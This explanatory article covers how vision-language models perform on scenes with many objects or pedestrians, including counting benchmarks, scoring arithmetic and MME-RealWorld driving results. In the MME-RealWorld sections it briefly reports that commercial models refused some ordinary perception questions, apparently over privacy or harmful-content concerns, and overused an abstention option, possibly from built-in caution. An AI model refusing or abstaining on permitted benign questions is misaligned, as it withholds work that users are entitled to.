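# How vision-language models perform when a scene holds many objects or people: the benchmarks and what they show

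## What vision-language models are asked to do with many objects

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. General-purpose assistants such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are vision-language models. People use them to describe photographs, read documents and interpret footage from streets and cars, where a single frame may hold dozens of people or vehicles. Researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well the models handle such scenes.

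Take one street scene. A car waits at a crossing, twelve pedestrians are in view, one of them wears a red coat, and a camera films for ten seconds. Here are five questions about it:

- How many pedestrians are there? This is counting. The model has to register every person once and needs to know nothing else about them.
- What is each of them doing? This is attribute reading. Besides recognising walking, waiting and phoning, the model has to attach each activity to the right person, a step known as binding.
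- Who is nearest the car? This is comparison, and it takes twelve distances, or at least a rough ranking of them.
- Who is walking with whom? This concerns relations, which belong to pairs. Twelve people form 66 possible pairs.
- Where did the person in red go? This is entity tracking: keeping hold of which person is which from one frame to the next.

An entity here is one object, vehicle or person that a question requires the model to tell apart from the others. The entity count is the number of entities a question depends on, which can be far smaller than the number in the picture. For a picture of twelve people, "What is the person in red doing?" has an entity count of one, although the model must first pick that person out of the twelve. "What is each of them doing?" has an entity count of twelve. The model can make a mistake on any of the twelve, so it can score lower on this question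 even when it is just as accurate on each person.

### From image to answer

Most vision-language models with published designs share one layout. *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts: an encoder that extracts features from the image, a language model, and a connector that converts those features into the form in which the language model receives words.

The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, in the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026). According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes an input of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches.

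The encoder is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. It updates the features of each patch using the features of all the others, so each patch's output carries some information about its surroundings. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring features down to a 16 × 16 grid. The language model receives the picture as these 256 units, called visual tokens.

The language model receives the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time. Fu and colleagues write the probability of each step as P(wₜ | w₍<t₎, w_V, w_T), where w₍<t₎ is the answer so far, w_V the visual tokens and w_T the question. When the model answers a counting question with "twelve", it does so because "twelve" is a likely continuation of those tokens. The model may first write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), such as numbering the pedestrians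 in a scene one by one, but its design does not require it to keep a tally.

Crowds might be a problem here because each person gets so few visual tokens. Each of Gemma 3's tokens stands for a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Shrinking a video frame 1,920 pixels wide to fit the model's input reduces a pedestrian 40 pixels wide to about 19, so two people walking side by side can fall inside one token. In *MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020), a set of crowd videos for testing tracking software, the densest training video averages 195 pedestrians per frame. At 256 tokens per image, that leaves about 1.3 tokens per pedestrian, even counting the tokens that cover only background.

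This is only a reason for suspicion, because a visual token is a long list of numbers and can hold information about several people. The number of tokens also differs a lot between models. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, turns a 336 × 336 image into 576 visual tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). InternVL3.5 makes 256 from a 448 × 448 view, but it can split a large picture into several views and encode each separately. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, accepts images at their own resolution and merges every 2 × 2 block of features into one token, so a larger image produces more tokens, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. A score on a crowded scene therefore depends partly on how many pixels the model received, which benchmark papers do not always report clearly.

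The grid's squares also ignore where one object stops and the next begins, so a nearby car can cover many tokens while a distant pedestrian shares one with a lamp post. Earlier vision-language systems often used region-based encoders, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as supplying one token for each region likely to contain an object. A patch-based model has to learn any grouping of tokens into people during training. It may well do so, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

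Video adds time to the same scheme. Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp, such as 3.0 seconds, before each group of frames. The timestamp shows when something appears, but it does not mark the red patch at three seconds and the red patch at four seconds as the same coat.

### Detectors and trackers keep a list

Computer vision has an older way of handling many objects, and it makes a useful contrast. An object detector takes an image and returns a box around each object it finds, with a confidence score. A multi-object tracker links those boxes across frames and gives every object an identity number. The result is a table. Two rows from the sample annotations that Dendorfer and colleagues print look like this, with positions and sizes in pixels:

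| Frame | Identity | Left | Top | Width | Height | Share visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 794.2 | 47.5 | 71.2 | 174.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 164.1 | 19.6 | 66.5 | 163.2 | 0.5 |

The linking step is fairly simple in its basic form. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026) use a tracker called SORT as their baseline in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*. For each new frame, the detector proposes boxes, and a motion model (a Kalman filter) predicts where each known person should now be, assuming steady movement. The tracker scores every pair of predicted and detected boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and an assignment algorithm picks the best overall pairing. Matched boxes extend existing tracks, and unmatched boxes that the detector is confident about start new ones. If a person disappears behind a bus, the tracker keeps predicting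 their position for a set number of frames in case they reappear. More elaborate trackers also compare people's appearance.

With such a table, counting the pedestrians in a frame means counting the rows for that frame. Following the person in red means finding their identity number once and reading off their later positions. Finding the person nearest the car is harder, because distance in the picture is not the same as distance on the street. The table also doesn't record what people are doing or who is with whom. A vision-language model's broader knowledge should help with those questions.

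The list's accuracy also depends on the detector. On one of the MOT20 test videos, the detector that Dendorfer and colleagues supplied found 55% of the annotated pedestrians, so a count from its boxes would also have been badly off. But these mistakes can still be inspected, because a missed person has no row in the list and a mix-up between two people appears as a swapped number. When a vision-language model answers "nine" for a group of twelve, the answer alone doesn't show which three it left out, or whether it ever separated them.

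*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of video from fixed infrastructure cameras, makes the same distinction for tracking. Dedicated systems maintain an explicit internal state and update it frame by frame, whereas the benchmark requires a general-purpose model to produce an object's whole path in a single pass. The distinction is becoming less clear, because vision-language models can write out coordinates as text, and *Molmo2* (2026) trains one specifically to point at objects and track them. But a model that can produce a list on request may not use one when someone simply asks how many people are crossing.

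### How many objects people can handle

People also have limits when judging how many objects they see. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons threw beans into a box and judged their number at a glance. He made no errors with four or fewer and became steadily less accurate beyond that, as *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* recounts. The quick, exact perception of small numbers is called subitizing. In *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, Trick and Pylyshyn (1994) report that it takes 40 to 100 milliseconds per item. Above about four items people have to count, which takes 250 to 350 milliseconds per item and produces more errors. Estimates of where people switch from subitizing to counting range from roughly three to six items.

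In the classic tracking experiment, reported in *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988), seven students watched ten identical crosses on a screen. One to five of the crosses flashed to show they were targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on the centre. The students had to press a key when a target briefly turned into a square, but not when another cross did. Because the crosses looked the same, the students could identify the targets only by keeping track of them as they moved. With five targets, the students still responded correctly 85.6% of the time, though errors and response times grew with the number of targets.

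In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) showed that the number of objects people can track depends on how fast the objects move. Earlier studies had settled on about four as the usual maximum, and many psychologists took this for a fixed feature of human vision. In the 2007 study, observers set the highest speed at which they could still follow a given number of targets among sixteen identical circles. That speed fell by 30% when the number of targets rose from one to two. People could follow up to eight targets at slow speeds, but only one at some high speeds. A second experiment tied the limit to spacing, that is, to how finely attention can separate a target from its neighbours.

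These figures are reference points, not pass marks for a machine. The limit of four in enumeration applies to a glance; someone with a minute to study a photograph can count thirty people without trouble. The tracking limit applies to identical objects, and a red coat in a grey crowd is much easier to follow. The tracking limit also needs careful interpretation, because for nearly two decades it seemed to depend on the number of objects, and then much of it turned out to depend on their speed and spacing.

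### Number and what comes with it

Tests of vision-language models have the same ambiguity. Suppose the number of pedestrians at the crossing rises from twelve to a hundred. The entity count of the question "how many are there?" rises, and so does density, the number of people per unit of picture area. People also start to overlap, hiding one another from view. If the camera has to pull back to fit them all in, each person takes up fewer pixels. The number of look-alikes grows too. If one pedestrian in ten wears a red coat, there is about one red coat among twelve pedestrians and about ten among a hundred. A model that does worse on the fuller picture could be failing for any of these reasons.

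One tracking study partly separates the factors. Yang and colleagues tested the same methods on three collections of video: MOT17 (streets and shopping malls), MOT20 (dense crowds) and DanceTrack (groups of dancers). The table shows their results for a tracker that combines position and appearance. Detection accuracy reflects how well it finds people, and association accuracy reflects how well it keeps the same identity for each person across frames.

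| | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People per image, on average | 21 | 127 | 8 |
| Overlapping neighbours per person | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Appearance | distinctive | distinctive | similar |
| Detection accuracy | 66.4 | 67.5 | 80.3 |
| Association accuracy | 72.0 | 69.6 | 49.4 |

MOT20 has six times as many people per image as MOT17, but its association accuracy is only 2.4 points lower. DanceTrack has the fewest people and the best detection, but by far the worst identity tracking, probably in large part because the dancers look alike. When the tracker matched people by appearance alone, association accuracy was 63.4 on MOT20 and 14.6 on DanceTrack. Similar appearance can't be the whole reason, because dancers also move less predictably than pedestrians, and MOT20's stationary camera makes tracking easier. These results come from dedicated trackers, so the numbers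 don't carry over to vision-language models, but they do show that a scene with fewer people can be harder.

When a vision-language model does worse on a picture with many people in it, the cause could be the number of entities or something that comes with the number. If small size is the cause, a sharper image or a closer crop should help. If the cause is interference, meaning confusion between objects that share some attributes, extra pixels may do little. If the number itself is the cause, the model would fail even with large, well-separated and distinctive objects.

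Computer-generated images allow a cleaner test than ordinary photographs usually do. In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) rendered chessboards and varied the number of pieces while holding the camera, lighting and other settings constant. They tested blur, overlap and camera distance separately. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, counted correctly 94% of the time with one to four pieces and 54% with ten to twenty-one. Shrinking objects can't explain that drop, but crowding could, because the board stays the same size and the pieces sit closer together as more are added.

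## How the number of entities changes a score even when skill stays the same

GPT-4.1's score fell from 94% to 54% on fuller chessboards. Some of that fall, perhaps most of it, could happen without the model getting worse at its task, because each extra object is another chance to make a mistake.

### The chance of a fully right answer

Suppose a model reads one pedestrian's activity correctly with probability p, and a question asks about n pedestrians. All-correct scoring gives credit only if the answer is right for every entity in the question. If mistakes on different pedestrians are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance of a fully right answer is pⁿ.

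| Accuracy per entity | 5 entities | 10 entities | 20 entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

A model that is right about nine pedestrians in ten gets 59% of five-person questions fully right, 35% of ten-person questions and 12% of twenty-person questions. Small differences in skill also grow with the number of people. On twenty-person questions, a model that is right about each pedestrian 95% of the time gets 36% fully right, compared with 12% for a model that is right 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

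The formula can also be used to calculate accuracy per entity from the overall score. If a model gets 35% of ten-pedestrian questions fully right, its accuracy per pedestrian is the tenth root of 0.35, or about 90%. Comparing these roots at different values of n is a quick check on whether skill has changed.

Scoring rules that give partial credit avoid this problem. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) gives a third of a point to a model that counts the squares correctly but miscounts the triangles and circles. Under this kind of scoring, a model with p = 0.9 would average 90% at any n. Exact counting behaves much like all-correct scoring, because one missed person makes the total wrong unless another is counted twice.

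### When mistakes come together

Mistakes within one picture are rarely independent. If the street is dark, everyone in it is hard to read. Suppose one picture in five is dark, and a model reads 98% of pedestrians correctly in clear pictures and 58% in dark ones. Its average is 90%, but it gets 65% of ten-pedestrian questions fully right, while a model with the same average and independent mistakes would get 35%. For twenty-pedestrian questions, the figures are 53% and 12%.

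Dependence between errors can also lower the score. A model that made exactly one mistake in every group of ten pedestrians would have 90% accuracy per pedestrian but never get a question fully right. With n entities and per-entity accuracy p, the all-correct score can lie anywhere from max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) to p.

*Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on photographs of museum objects, asking for each object's title, culture, period, origin and creator. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 30% and 53% on the separate fields. Multiplying its five accuracies gives 1.5%, but it got all five fields right for 7.4% of the objects, almost five times as many. The other eight models also got all five right more often than the product of their accuracies. These were five facts about one object, so the gap may be larger or smaller for five pedestrians.

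The tendency of one mistake to lead to another may matter much less. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that in language models' written reasoning, 3.1% of steps went wrong after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout, 53% of twenty-step runs would have no errors, compared with 51% if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate.

Shared difficulty pushes scores up, so a score above pⁿ is not unusual. The most likely explanation for a score well below pⁿ is that accuracy per entity fell as the number of entities rose.

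### Pairs grow faster than people

A scene with n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 190 for twenty. If errors were independent, a model that judged 99% of pairs correctly would get every pair right 64% of the time for ten people and 15% for twenty. Independence is a poor assumption, though, because misplacing one of twenty people can spoil all 19 pairs that include that person.

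Many relation questions need far fewer judgements than there are pairs in the scene. To find the pedestrian nearest the car, a model can go through the group once and keep track of the nearest so far, which takes 19 comparisons for twenty pedestrians. Whether the man in the hat is walking with the woman in red depends on one pair, however many other people are on the street.

### What multiple choice does to the score

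Multiple choice can reduce the number of entities a model must get right, even when the wording of the question stays the same. For example, a question about ten pedestrians might have four options that each list all ten activities. If the wrong options differ from the right one only in what the man with the umbrella is doing, the model only has to recognize his activity. A model that is right about each person with probability p = 0.9 would then score about 90%, instead of the 35% it would score if it had to get all ten right.

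If each wrong option changes a different pedestrian, a model can rule out all the wrong options by reading three pedestrians correctly, which puts the score at 73% or more. A model could also find the right option by majority vote without looking at the picture, because at least three of the four options describe each pedestrian correctly.

Guessing raises low scores more than high ones. With m options, a model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest scores

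s = k + (1 − k)/m.

Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

With five options, random guessing is expected to score 20%. Correcting for chance rescales scores so that this level becomes 0%, which turns a score of 36% into 20%. Without the correction, a fall from 90% to 12% would appear as a fall from 92% to 30%.

The number of answer options matters when comparing benchmarks, because random guesses are right more often when there are fewer options. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to count objects and offered twelve options. The three weakest models averaged 21%, or 14% after correcting for guessing. With five options, the same 21% would correct to about 1%.

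The correction assumes that a model picks each option equally often when it guesses. An abstention option, meant for cases where none of the other answers is right or the object is not there, can break this assumption. *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave every question five options, with E as the abstention option. E was correct for at most 5% of the questions, but nearly all the models checked chose it much more often.

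A model that picks E whenever it can't work out the answer scores about 5% on those questions, while random guessing scores 20%. If it works out the correct answer to 10% of all the questions, its total is about 14.5%, which is still worse than guessing at random on every question. It has to work out about 16% of the answers to reach the chance level.

This lowers the score more when a question involves more pedestrians. Suppose the model is sure and correct about each pedestrian nine times in ten, and picks E if it is unsure about any of them. It scores about 90% with one pedestrian, 38% with ten and 17% with twenty. The score with twenty is below chance, even though the model's accuracy on each pedestrian is the same.

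A score below chance reflects how a model answers and is weak evidence of what it sees. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 26% on MME-RealWorld's questions about one pedestrian's movement and 10% on those about several. Zhang and colleagues found that commercial models refused some questions, apparently over privacy or harmful content, which lowers the score further if a refusal counts as wrong.

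### Size changes along with number

The driving questions in MME-RealWorld concentrate on objects that cover less than 1/100 of the picture. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models tested, shrinks each picture to 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so such an object is equal in area to less than six patches.

A square object of that size is 2.4 patches wide, so it has the area of about six patches but touches at least nine, and at least five of those also contain some of its surroundings. The benchmark's pictures average about 2,000 × 1,500 pixels, so shrinking them discards some 96% of the pixels. A model that accepts 672 × 672 pixels keeps four times as many.

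In ordinary photographs, smaller objects also tend to appear in more crowded scenes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in two popular benchmarks by the size of the target, meaning the object or text each question is about. In GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, pictures with the smallest targets held 19.2 other objects on average, against 14.6 for the largest. In TextVQA, which tests reading, the smallest targets appeared with 14.9 other pieces of text on average and the largest with 7.6. Comparing crowded pictures with sparser ones in these benchmarks would therefore also mean comparing small targets with large ones.

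The same researchers then separated the two factors by having five open models read numbers on a white background. Enlarging a number without making it sharper helped most of the models. Adding other numbers to the image could lower accuracy, so size and the presence of other numbers each had a separate effect.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tested the effect of target size by cropping images. Models did worst on TextVQA when the target covered less than 0.5% of the picture, and a crop around the target improved their answers significantly. The paper concludes that size causes the problem. But a crop also shows the target apart from its neighbours, so part of the gain could come from models having fewer things to confuse it with.

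### Changing only the number

A fair test varies the number of entities but keeps their size, overlap and similarity fixed, as well as the answer options and the wording of the question. *Counting Circuits* (2026) does this with one to ten black dots of equal size, each centred in its own 28-pixel square. *Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) leaves irrelevant objects out of its main synthetic images, so that a model can't miscount by mistaking one for the target, and tests such distractors separately. For a more realistic test, it uses photographs of scenes to which someone added objects step by step, up to twenty.

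The wording of the question can also change the score. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) asked several questions about the same images of patterned objects. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model counted correctly 24% of the time when the question asked only for the number of objects, and 13% of the time when the question also named their pattern, colour and shape.

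It is impossible to hold everything fixed at once. If objects keep their size on a canvas that doesn't grow, more of them cover more of it. NumerosityVLM deals with this by running several versions of the same test, with 1 to 100 objects that never overlap:

| What stays fixed | Accuracy of the four stronger models |
| --- | --- |
| Size of each object | 77.8% |
| Total area of all objects | 79.1% |
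| Size of each object, and roughly the outline of the group | 77.7% |

Across all the test's versions, the same models averaged 94.9% with one to four objects, 85.6% with five to twenty and 52.2% with twenty to a hundred. The number of objects affected scores far more than the changes in size or spacing did. Exact scoring explains only part of the drop, since the average error as a share of the true count also grew, from 2% to 17%. The size comparison is weakest at the highest counts, where the models did worst, because Fu and colleagues fixed the total area at a value that makes a hundred objects exactly as large as in the first version.

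### BYO-Eval's chessboards

BYO-Eval, the source of the GPT-4.1 figures, uses the 3D program Blender to render every combination of the settings a user chooses to vary, and it works out the right answer from the saved details of each scene. For the counting series, Arnould and colleagues put 1 to 21 pieces on a chessboard and tested eight models, with 40 samples for each number of pieces. The table shows five of the models. Its last row is a calculated score, the average of pⁿ over every number of pieces, with p = 0.96.

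| | 1–4 pieces | 5–9 pieces | 10–21 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75% | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75% | 57% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 34% | 17% |
| Constant 96% per piece | 90% | 75% | 54% |

GPT-4.1's scores on boards with five or more pieces match those of a model that handles each piece correctly 96% of the time, however full the board is. If crowding made individual pieces much harder to see, its scores should have fallen faster. This evidence is only suggestive, because miscounts can cancel out and the model may not count piece by piece. The fit is worse for other models. If reliability per piece stayed constant, Llama 4 Scout's 61% on medium boards would predict about 34% on full ones, but it scored 27%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 40% on full boards, above the predicted 31% or so.

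The other series show that models can make many errors even with few objects. GPT-4.1 identified a single piece correctly 68% of the time at a fixed camera distance, and 56% when the distance ranged from 1.7 to 7.5 metres. With one to four blurred pieces, its relative error depended mainly on the blur and hardly on the number of pieces.

Results for one kind of object may not apply to another. GPT-4.1 slightly overcounted chess pieces on full boards, but undercounted playing cards by two or three on average when there were more than nine on a table.

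Arnould and colleagues also recreated 80 of the chess scenes as real photographs. For most models, the average counts on real and rendered images correlated almost perfectly. This doesn't establish that the models count equally accurately on both, because any model whose answers rise steadily with the true number will produce a high correlation. The photographs also showed at most eight pieces, fewer than the scenes where accuracy was lowest.

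### Checks before blaming entity count

A benchmark result supports the claim that more entities make a model worse if it passes these checks:

- Accuracy per entity falls as the number rises. If only all-correct scores are available, they should fall clearly below pⁿ, with p taken from comparable questions about one entity.
- The wrong options can't be ruled out by reading one or two entities, and the comparison corrects for the number of options.
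- Abstentions and refusals don't account for the drop. This requires their frequency at each entity count, or at least the accuracy on questions where the model chose another option.
- Each entity keeps about the same number of pixels after the model has resized the picture, with no more overlap and no more look-alikes than before.
- The questions about one entity and about many use the same wording and ask for the same kind of judgement.
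- The drop is larger than chance variation. With 160 questions, a score near 30% is uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

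## MME-RealWorld: questions about one pedestrian and about several

MME-RealWorld, the benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 26% for one pedestrian and 10% for several, has separate driving questions about one pedestrian, several pedestrians, one vehicle and several vehicles. Zhang and colleagues give a score for each, which allows a comparison between one entity and several. Nearly all of the 29 models they tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, did worse on several pedestrians than on one, but the details make it hard to attribute the difference to the number of pedestrians.

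### Images, questions and options

Zhang and colleagues selected 13,366 images from more than 300,000 in public datasets and on the internet. Twenty-five annotators and seven experts wrote 29,429 questions about them by hand, roughly four-fifths in English and the rest in Chinese. The questions cover five domains: text in everyday scenes, diagrams and tables, aerial and satellite images, driving, and monitoring (images from surveillance cameras and drones).

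The object a question is about may cover at most a tenth of the picture. For most driving questions the limit is a hundredth, which is the area of a square about 173 pixels wide in a picture of average size (2,000 × 1,500 pixels).

The abstention option, E, usually reads "The image does not feature the object". The annotators took the other wrong options from text in the image or wrote them to resemble the right answer. Models are prompted to reply with only a letter, so the main results mostly measure answers without a written chain of thought.

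At least two researchers checked each question. Zhang and colleagues say most of the questions are hard even for people, but their driving and monitoring results include no human scores.

For the driving domain, they chose 2,715 photographs from cameras at the front of cars. One researcher wrote the questions from labels that already came with the photographs, and another reviewed them. These are the subtasks that matter most here:

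| Driving subtask | Questions | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion of one pedestrian | 164 | Find the person described and name the activity |
| Motion of several pedestrians | 492 | Choose the right tally of standing and moving |
| Motion of one vehicle | 158 | Find the vehicle described and name its motion |
| Motion of several vehicles | 823 | Choose the right tally of parked and moving |
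| Counting | 720 | Count one kind of object, sometimes a rare one such as dogs |
| Identification | 1,101 | Choose the right list of objects ahead, with quantities |
| Relation between two road users | 201 | Decide how one should react to the other, and why |

Questions about one pedestrian test different abilities from questions about several, as examples from Zhang and colleagues show. One asks what the pedestrian in a black top on the right is doing, and the options are walking on the sidewalk, jaywalking, standing, and waiting to cross. The model has to find the right person and tell four activities apart. Another asks for the status of the pedestrians ahead, with options such as three standing and three moving, or two standing and two moving. Here the model only has to tell standing from moving, but it also has to count each group.

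Some tallies say "many" instead of giving a number, so the model also has to judge how many pedestrians count as many. But a model that detects six people can choose a tally of three and three over one of two and two without identifying who is moving. The example about several cars lists the same tally twice, so it has four different options instead of five.

### One road user against several

The table shows five of the models, two open (InternVL-2 from Shanghai AI Lab and Cambrian-1-8B from New York University) and three commercial. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with a 95% margin for sampling error. The margin is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions.

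| Pedestrians | One | Several | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-2 | 34.76% | 17.24% | −17.5 ± 8.0 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 32.32% | 14.00% | −18.3 ± 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 26.22% | 9.94% | −16.3 ± 7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.32% | 31.64% | −0.7 ± 8.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.54% | 16.02% | +7.5 ± 5.4 |

For InternVL-2, Cambrian-1-8B and GPT-4o, the drop from one pedestrian to several is about twice its margin of error, so chance in which questions were sampled is unlikely to explain it. Claude's scores on the two subtasks are too close for samples of this size to distinguish. Gemini did better on several pedestrians than on one.

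The results for vehicles are even less uniform:

| Vehicles | One | Several | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-2 | 39.24% | 30.98% | −8.3 ± 8.2 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 50.00% | 33.29% | −16.7 ± 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23.42% | 25.39% | +2.0 ± 7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.45% | 35.48% | +17.0 ± 6.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.13% | 30.23% | +20.1 ± 5.7 |

Claude and Gemini scored far higher on questions about several vehicles than on questions about one. Either extra road users don't make every model worse, or some other cause was strong enough to hide the effect.

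The five models are not typical in this respect. Of all 29 models, 27 scored lower on questions about several pedestrians than on questions about one, and all but Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o scored lower on several vehicles than on one. These results support the idea that groups are harder, but many of the models that did worse on groups seem to have relied on answering habits that happen to score better on the questions about one road user.

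### What a fixed answer scores

Four of the weaker models, two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and two of the similar ShareGPT4V, tied exactly on questions about one pedestrian (31.10%), several pedestrians (25.96%) and several vehicles (24.91%). Four models are very unlikely to tie on hundreds of questions unless they give nearly the same answers. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller models tend to choose the first option, A, when unsure. These four most likely chose A almost every time, so their scores would roughly match how often A was correct.

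A model that always chose A would score about 31% on the questions about one pedestrian. InternVL-2's 35% is less than four points above that, and Claude's 32% is about one point above. The best of the 29 models, an open model called Monkey, scored 37.20%, which is still too close to 31% to be clear evidence of skill with 164 questions. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence that models can handle one pedestrian, so it doesn't show that they do well with one and then fail with a group.

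On questions about several pedestrians, only Claude scored above the 26% that a model would get by always choosing the same answer. The scores on questions about several vehicles are better evidence of skill, because Claude scored about 11 points more than a model would get by doing so on those questions, and Cambrian-1-8B about eight points more.

The questions about one vehicle have a similar problem. Three models from different developers all scored exactly 60.76% on them, or 96 out of 158. Perhaps one kind of motion is the right answer to most of these questions, and all three models nearly always picked it. One of the three, Monkey, scored 24.30% on the questions about several vehicles. Such a drop could occur because a model's usual answer is right less often, even if the model perceives several vehicles as well as it perceives one.

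The driving questions in the Chinese version are translations of a subset of the English ones, with 100 in each of these subtasks. Zhang and colleagues report much the same pattern on them for Claude (31% and 31%), GPT-4o (24% and 12%) and InternVL-2 (37% and 13%). But Monkey, which fell from 37% to 18% in English, rose from 26% to 41% in Chinese. The pedestrians were the same, so the language of the question must have affected Monkey's answers in a way that has little to do with crowds.

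Comparing several vehicles with several pedestrians is fairer than comparing one with several, because both subtasks ask for counts in the same format. InternVL-2 scored 31% on vehicles and 17% on pedestrians, and GPT-4o scored 25% and 10%. Of the 29 models, 25 did better on vehicles, and the other four apparently always chose A. Unless the groups of pedestrians were larger, the number of entities can't explain this gap. Pedestrians are smaller than cars and block one another from view more easily, and it is probably harder to tell from a still photograph whether someone is walking than whether a car is parked.

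Zhang and colleagues tried to make small objects larger by cutting each picture into nine pieces, asking the question about each piece and taking a majority vote among the answers other than E. InternVL-2's average on the driving perception questions fell from 35.46% to 31.58%, and Qwen2-VL's hardly changed. This doesn't rule out size as a cause, because cutting up a picture creates other problems. It can split an object in two, and "the pedestrian on the right" no longer means the same person in every piece. Questions that ask for a count across the whole street also can't be answered from a single piece.

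### Scores below chance

On questions about several pedestrians, 21 of the 29 models scored below the chance level of 20%. If errors on individual pedestrians simply multiplied, as in the pⁿ formula, scores would fall towards 20% as groups grew, but not below it. Sampling error could explain InternVL-2's 17%, but not Cambrian-1-8B's 14% or GPT-4o's 10%, so something made these two models choose wrong options more often than random guessing would.

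Overuse of the abstention option, E, is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in particular tended to choose it when unsure. In the monitoring domain, GPT-4o chose it for over 35% of its answers. The researchers think models overuse E mainly because they fail to find the objects, but also suggest that commercial models may be cautious by design.

To estimate roughly how much abstention would explain GPT-4o's 10%, suppose E is the right answer to 5% of the questions, the upper limit for the whole benchmark, and the other right answers are spread evenly over A to D. A model that ignored the image, chose E 35% of the time and otherwise guessed among A to D would score about 17%. It would have to choose E about 74% of the time to score 10%. So GPT-4o either abstained much more often on groups of pedestrians than it did in monitoring, or had other problems as well.

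Refusals could have pushed the score below chance, but so could wrong answer options that matched the mistakes a model was likely to make. A model that overlooks two distant pedestrians will consistently pick a count that is too small, if one is offered. In that case, the low score would reflect a failure to see everyone in the group.

The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues report how often models chose E for each domain but not for each subtask. They also give a single score for groups of all sizes, so readers can't check whether larger groups are harder. Most of the questions about several pedestrians use different photographs from the questions about one, and the photographs were not matched for distance, lighting or overlap.

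### Many objects, or only two

Two other driving subtasks involve several objects, and models' scores on them are not especially low. The last row shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results, as an estimate of what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

| | Identification | Counting | Relation between two road users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-2 | 46.68% | 34.58% | 21.89% |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 56.77% | 33.06% | 11.44% |
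| GPT-4o | 15.26% | 32.22% | 16.92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.66% | 33.19% | 24.38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.61% | 31.31% | 23.88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.25% | 26.81% | 25.37% |

Identification questions cover the most objects, because each option lists several kinds with quantities. Claude and Cambrian-1-8B also got their highest driving perception scores on these questions, probably because the options differ a lot. In one example, the options include one bus, many cars and a pedestrian; two traffic cones and a construction vehicle; and many cars and one barrier. A model that notices the bus can rule out the last two, so it may have to get only one or two objects right.

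GPT-4o's 15% on identification is well below chance. In the printed example, option E is "All the above answers are wrong", so a model that finds a small fault in each of the other options might choose it. This may have lowered GPT-4o's score in particular, but there is no breakdown to confirm it.

Relation questions involve only two road users, yet none of the five models beat the fixed answer. The subtask requires more than recognizing objects and people. In one example, the model has to say what a pedestrian crossing the road should do about a white truck, and each option pairs an action with a reason, such as staying still to follow traffic rules or speeding up to avoid a collision. A model could identify both the truck and the pedestrian perfectly and still choose a different answer from the annotator's. The scores do show that a question about only two road users can be very hard for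 the models.

### Counting a crowd and describing one person

The result for pedestrians seems to reverse in the monitoring domain. InternVL-2 correctly answered 59.68% of the questions about the number of people, but only 12.04% (13 of 108) of those about a particular person's attributes, such as colours and the direction the person is facing.

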